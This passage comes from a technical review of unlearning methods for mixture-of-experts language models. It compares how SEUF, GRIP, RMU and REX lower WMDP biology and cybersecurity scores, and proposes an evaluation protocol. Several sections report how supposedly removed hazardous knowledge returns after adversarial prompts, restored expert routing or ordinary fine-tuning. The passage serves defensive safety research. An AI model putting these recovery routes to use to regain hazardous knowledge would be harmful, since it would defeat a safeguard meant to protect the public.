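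The choice of WMDP subjects matters because the starting scores differ so much. Xie and colleagues average biology and cybersecurity. In their rerun of SEUF on DeepSeek, the average implies that 86% of the knowledge was removed, but the shares were 97% for biology and only 62% for cybersecurity. Newer models start with even higher scores. Jin and colleagues report that RMU lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score on the biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. That drop of 39 percentage points is more than twice Qwen1.5-MoE's entire above-chance margin on cybersecurity, but it removed only 67% of the newer model's knowledge. Their own method, REX, lowered the score to 32.4%, removing 87%.

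Zhu and colleagues interpret strongly negative privacy leakage as too much unlearning, but the MUSE benchmark defines it as too little. Their values range from −21 to −43. If the benchmark's definition applies, an attacker could still detect that the model had trained on the forgotten articles, even where word-for-word recall was zero. Zhu and colleagues do not base any of their comparisons on this measure.

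Single runs, such as those of Zhuang and colleagues, add further uncertainty, which repeating only the unlearning step may not remove. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) distinguishes randomness in unlearning from randomness in training the original model. In its image-classification experiments, the result could depend strongly on which trained model unlearning started from.

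The reason is statistical. If $m$ original models each go through unlearning $n$ times, the variance of the average result is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{unlearn}}^2}{mn}$$

With one original model, increasing $n$ reduces only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.03 across training runs and 0.02 across unlearning runs. Ten unlearning runs from one model then give a standard error of 0.031, while two from each of five models give 0.015.

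Training several large language models from scratch to test an unlearning method is rarely affordable. A developer who wants to remove knowledge from one particular model doesn't need to, because only the randomness of unlearning matters for that model. A claim that training one expert is enough for mixture-of-experts models in general needs to be tested on several starting models, and released models are a practical but imperfect substitute for ones trained from scratch.

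### A protocol for comparing methods

1. **Measure the original model first.** Use the same prompts, questions and model version before and after unlearning, and report each WMDP subject separately. Biology gives more precise results than cybersecurity on Qwen1.5-MoE, because the model starts much further above chance. The standard error in the share removed is about 3 percentage points on biology and 6 on cybersecurity.

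2. **Plot a curve for each method.** Tune the learning rate separately, save checkpoints at regular intervals, and plot the share of utility kept against the share of knowledge removed. Choose the level for the main comparison in advance, such as 90% removed. Use one half of the questions to choose the checkpoint and the other half to report the result.

3. **Run each method with several seeds.** Three to five runs would at least show whether a difference of 0.02 is larger than the usual variation. For localised unlearning, each run should also draw a new sample of the forget set for ranking the experts, because a different sample could select a different expert. Several randomly chosen experts make a useful control.

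4. **Test knowledge close to the forgotten topic.** For WMDP, this means reporting virology and computer security separately from the MMLU average. An average MMLU subject has only about 250 questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.03, so a small drop in one subject would need a larger set of questions to confirm.

5. **Report routing stability beside accuracy.** Measure it on retain text that played no part in training or in correcting the routers, and track the target experts' activation frequencies on the forget set as well. If utility and stability are both low, misrouted text may be the cause, and correcting the routers is worth trying. If utility is low but stability is high, damage to the experts or changes in the gating scores are more likely.

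## Testing whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden

A model can score 0.25 on WMDP because it no longer has the knowledge or because something keeps the knowledge from reaching the answer. The test can't distinguish these cases, but hidden knowledge can return later if someone rewords the question, changes the routing, or fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

### What a low forget score leaves open

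Suppose experts A, B and C help answer a question. Each one adds to or subtracts from the correct option's lead over the highest-scoring wrong option, and the model picks the correct option if the total is positive.

| | A | B | C | Replacement experts | Lead of correct option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | 3.0 |
| Only A trained | −2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | −0.5 |
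| A and B bypassed | – | – | 0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Knowledge removed | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

The second and third rows give the same wrong answer. When the router bypasses A and B, both experts keep all their knowledge, and sending the question back to them restores the full lead of 3.0. When unlearning changes only A, restoring the routing does nothing, but B and C still support the correct option. Later training would only have to raise A's contribution by a little more than 0.5 to bring the correct answer back.

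SEUF is designed to prevent the bypass, but training a single expert does not fix the other weakness. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each token uses six routed and two shared experts in each of 26 layers, or 208 in total, and SEUF changes at most one of them. The others keep their original weights, so they still hold whatever knowledge of the subject they had.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a similar problem at the level of layers. For the same input, hidden states before and after unlearning were nearly the same in the first two-thirds of the layers and differed sharply only in the later ones. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly changes how the model produces its output and leaves the encoded knowledge largely intact. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the measurement. Similar hidden states show that the model still processes the question in the same way, but they don't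 show that it still stores the answer.

### Adversarial prompts and restored routing

Zhuang and colleagues attacked DeepSeek-V2-Lite with optimised adversarial prompts after applying SEUF with gradient ascent (GA) on RWKU. The attack recovered nothing, and the forget score was 0.01 both before and after it. The attack lowered the target expert's affinity score, but that expert still ranked first in its layer.

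This is good evidence that prompts of this kind can't easily extract the forgotten facts from this model, but weaker evidence that the facts are gone. On the attacked questions, the model still relied heavily on the one expert that unlearning had damaged, so the result doesn't show what the other experts could contribute without it. Zhuang and colleagues also didn't attack a model trained with GA alone, which might have resisted equally well.

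Zhu and colleagues recovered knowledge from a model unlearned with SEUF. They tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on the WMDP cybersecurity questions and compared SEUF with ordinary unlearning and with GRIP's training-time restriction on the routers. The table gives the accuracy in each test; chance is 0.25.

| Method | Ordinary test | Original expert choices restored | Altered prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.37–0.38 |
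| SEUF | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33–0.34 |
| GRIP | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.28–0.29 |
| Dense model, for reference | 0.25 | – | 0.27–0.28 |

Restoring the original expert choices raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for ordinary unlearning, 8 for SEUF and 3 for GRIP. Altered prompts raised it by an average of 11.5, 8.5 and 4.5 points, respectively. Corrected for guessing, the accuracies with the original expert choices restored mean that the model could still answer about 16% of the questions after ordinary unlearning, 11% after SEUF and 3% after GRIP. The altered prompts matter more in practice because they don't require access to the model's weights.

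The routing figures have two weaknesses. Zhu and colleagues tested only questions whose routing had changed during unlearning, and these questions may differ between methods. The accuracies in the ordinary test match those for the full question set, so the gains may have been calculated by comparing accuracy on the selected questions with accuracy on the full set.

GRIP's gain may also be small partly because unlearning barely changed the routing, in which case restoring it couldn't recover much even if the experts still held the knowledge. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the version of GRIP that trained only one expert had equally stable routing on retain data, yet restoring its routing recovered 7 points. Training more experts therefore seems to have removed more knowledge, as Zhu and colleagues argue.

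Even a gain of zero would not prove that the knowledge is gone. The test restores the choice of experts but not the hidden states that those experts used to receive. RMU fills the hidden states with noise, so an expert could keep its knowledge and still produce nothing useful. The gains are best read as a minimum estimate of the knowledge that remains.

### Why the two results for SEUF differ

The two papers used different types of test. Prompting leaves the router as it is, whereas restoring its original choices of experts overrides it. This difference can't fully explain the disagreement, because altered prompts also recovered knowledge from the SEUF model of Zhu and colleagues.

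The difference between the benchmarks probably matters more. On RWKU, the model has to produce the answer itself, while on WMDP it can score above chance by ruling out some of the wrong options. Small remnants of knowledge can therefore raise a WMDP score and leave an RWKU score at zero.

The unlearning objectives also differ. GA had already brought the RWKU forget score to about zero, possibly by making the model produce nonsense about the people in the forget set, and nonsense would score zero under any prompt. The SEUF model on WMDP apparently used RMU, which doesn't directly train against the answer.

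The two papers also used different base models, and Zhu and colleagues tested only an approximation of SEUF, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier one. Running both kinds of test on one SEUF model, with both benchmarks, would show which difference matters.

### What ordinary fine-tuning brings back

Developers often fine-tune a model after unlearning, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when fine-tuned on harmless data that doesn't contain it. A model retrained from scratch without the forget set should not, because it never learned that content. If knowledge returns after unrelated training, it was probably still in the weights after unlearning.

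*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) includes a reference model trained only on retained data. Even after fine-tuning that used a small part of the forget set, this model still completed the forgotten answers poorly from a short opening. In the unlearned models, recovery depended on the objective and the optimiser. NPO ended with the least recovery, while models unlearned with RMU rebounded more sharply under AdamW than under an optimiser that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Several of SEUF's best WMDP results came from RMU, so they may be among the less durable ones.

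Jin and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on mixture-of-experts models. They compared REX, which moves hazardous knowledge into new experts and then deletes them, with nine methods that overwrite existing weights. They then fine-tuned each model in the same way on 250 million tokens of instruction data, from which they had removed the life-science parts. The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent for REX and RMU, before and after fine-tuning.

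| Model and subject | Original | RMU, before | RMU, after | REX, before | REX, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2 | 44.1 | 78.3 | 32.4 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4 | 37.4 | 82.0 | 29.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9 | 29.2 | 60.8 | 33.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 27.5 | 40.6 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 35.7 | 51.2 | 26.3 | 29.8 |
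| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 26.8 | 35.7 | 29.4 | 34.0 |

On Qwen3.5 and biology, RMU was the best of the nine baselines before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the share of knowledge removed fell from 67% to 8% for RMU and from 87% to 69% for REX. NPO's final score was slightly lower than RMU's, at 76.0%, but NPO had removed little knowledge to begin with, and its score before fine-tuning was 76.4%.

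The same fine-tuning raised the original model's biology score by only 0.8 points. The RMU model is very unlikely to have learned 34 points' worth of biology from instruction data without life-science text, so RMU must have left most of that knowledge in the weights.

REX ended with the lowest accuracy in all six settings, but its lead over the baselines varied widely. With Gemma 4 on cybersecurity, its final accuracy was only 1.5 points below that of the best baseline. With Intern-S2 on biology, the model treated with REX regained 25 points, and less than half of the original margin was still missing. Each result comes from a single run.

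Jin and colleagues describe SEUF as a method that overwrites weights inside experts the released model keeps, but it was not among the nine baselines they tested, so how well its unlearning holds up under this fine-tuning is unknown. The same applies to GRIP and TRACE.

There is reason to expect SEUF's forgetting to fade, because the method uses the same objectives as the baselines and leaves every other expert intact. But fine-tuning on text that seldom reaches the damaged expert would repair it slowly, although changes elsewhere in the model could compensate. Training SEUF models on the same 250 million tokens would be a simple test.

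### How REX moves knowledge into removable experts

REX begins by adding eight new experts to every layer, each a copy of an existing expert chosen with the difference score described earlier. It also scales down the originals by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7, because at full strength they would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would severely damage general abilities.

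The next stage trains the model on a mixture of hazardous and general text, using two masks. The first mask restricts the gradients so that hazardous text can update only the added experts and the routers, while general text can update only the original experts and the routers. Attention and the shared experts stay frozen. For general text only, the second mask sets the routing scores of the added experts to minus infinity before the top-K selection, so the original experts learn to handle this text without the added experts. This training doesn't refresh the original experts' hazardous knowledge, so that knowledge is supposed to fade.

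Two extra losses train the routers to separate the two kinds of text. Let $\bar z$ be the average share of the selected experts' total weight that goes to the added experts. The first loss is

$$L_{\text{mass}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_h \max(0,\ \tau_h-\bar z) & \text{on hazardous text}\\[2pt] \lambda_s \max(0,\ \bar z-\tau_s) & \text{on general text}\end{cases}$$

On Qwen3.5, $\tau_h$ is 0.75 and $\tau_s$ is 0.02, so the loss is zero once the added experts receive at least 75% of the weight on hazardous text and at most 2% on general text.

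A limit on the total weight doesn't stop an added expert from entering the top K with a small weight, so the second loss acts on the ranking. For each general token, let $s_K$ be the K-th highest raw score among the original experts and $h_{\max}$ the highest among the added ones. The loss is the average over general tokens of

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \delta-(s_K-h_{\max})\bigr)$$

with $\delta = 0.1$. If $s_K$ is 1.50 and $h_{\max}$ is 1.45, the added expert is already outside the top K, but the gap of 0.05 is too small and the loss is 0.05. If $h_{\max}$ rises to 1.60, the router would select the added expert and the loss grows to 0.20.

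The separation was only partial. After this stage, the added experts received 65–76% of the routing weight on hazardous biology text and 35–47% on cybersecurity text. On general text, their share reached 20% in the worst case, far above the 2% ceiling.

Jin and colleagues tested the method's components on Intern-S2, with biology as the target knowledge, by deleting the added experts and measuring the remaining accuracy. Accuracy was 64.3% with all the components, 65.9% without the mask on general text, and 70.2% without the routing losses. With gradient masking alone it was 68.4%, so the mask on general text seems to help remove knowledge only when the routing losses are present.

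"Moving" the knowledge is a loose description, because in four of the six settings, including Qwen3.5 on biology, the added experts had a learning rate of zero. They stayed essentially as copied, while the routers learned to use them and the original experts lost some of their knowledge. Training wrote anything into the added experts only on biology with Intern-S2 and Gemma 4.

The developer then deletes the added experts and the router's vectors for them, and cleans up the remainder with RMU. The cleanup changes only the experts in a few early layers.

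To fine-tune the model further, the developer puts the added experts back, trains the complete model, and deletes those experts again before release. The router is meant to send text related to the hazardous subject to the added experts, so that most of the relearning happens there. The developer can also keep the complete model for authorised users, such as biosecurity researchers.

### How much of REX's removal lasts

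The next table separates the effects of deletion, cleanup and the order of fine-tuning. All figures are WMDP biology accuracy in per cent.

| Stage | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Added experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| Cleanup alone, nothing added or deleted | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deletion and cleanup | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| Then fine-tuned without the added experts | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
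| Then fine-tuned with them, deleted at the end | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

Deletion alone left most of the hazardous knowledge in the model. On Qwen3.5, it lowered the score by 20 points, and the RMU cleanup lowered it by another 30.

The added experts carry a great deal of knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 raised its accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%. But much of the same knowledge must also have remained elsewhere, or the deletion would have lowered accuracy further.

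The reported 42.8% depends on fine-tuning with the added experts in place. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5 without them, its accuracy returned to 63.0%, almost exactly its level after deletion and before the cleanup. Intern-S2 shows the same pattern, with 64.6% and 64.3%. On these two models, fine-tuning appears to have undone the whole effect of the cleanup and left only the effect of the deletion. Part of the cleanup's effect remained on Gemma 4, and on all three models for cybersecurity.

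This matters for open-weight models, because people who download the public version don't have the added experts. Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final public model a second time. Since much of its low score still depends on the cleanup, a second round of fine-tuning might well bring Qwen3.5 back towards 63%. They also did not try fine-tuning on biology itself, which would be a harder test than fine-tuning on instruction data with the life sciences removed.

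REX still has an advantage in the less favourable comparison. Qwen3.5 reached 63.0% after deletion, compared with 78.8% when it went through the same cleanup and fine-tuning with nothing added or deleted. Across the three models, deletion lowered accuracy after fine-tuning by about 16 points on biology and 2 to 9 points on cybersecurity.

The method also removes harmless knowledge. On Qwen3.5, average accuracy on the ten biology and health subjects in MMLU fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, then recovered to 72.8% with fine-tuning. Accuracy on all other subjects fell by less than three points. The baseline, RMU, left the overall MMLU score unchanged at 82.4%, but the return of the hazardous knowledge suggests that RMU had removed little of it.

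### Training cost and target data

REX's first training stage used 209 to 273 million tokens for each biology model, including 157 to 164 million tokens of hazardous text. This stage trains nearly all the routed experts and every router. For a 35-billion-parameter model, AdamW's running averages could take up to about 280 GB of memory, compared with the 70 MB estimated earlier for SEUF on DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The cleanup adds another pass over hazardous text.

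The later fine-tuning takes little extra work if the developer was going to do it anyway. On Qwen3.5, adding eight experts to the original 256 increases the number of routed experts by only 3%, and the router still selects eight per token.

REX also seems to need a large amount of target text. The cybersecurity forget set is much smaller than the biology one, so the first stage used only 9 to 12 million tokens in total. Deleting the added experts lowered accuracy by 14.4 points on Qwen3.5 and 12.8 on Intern-S2, but only 1.5 on Gemma 4. Almost all of the forgetting on Gemma 4 came from the cleanup.

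SEUF can work with far less text than REX, since about 100,000 tokens are enough to rank the experts. A developer asked to remove one person's details would have far too little text to repeat the REX experiments, but could at least train a single expert. REX is more practical for a developer who has a large hazardous corpus and controls the fine-tuning before release.
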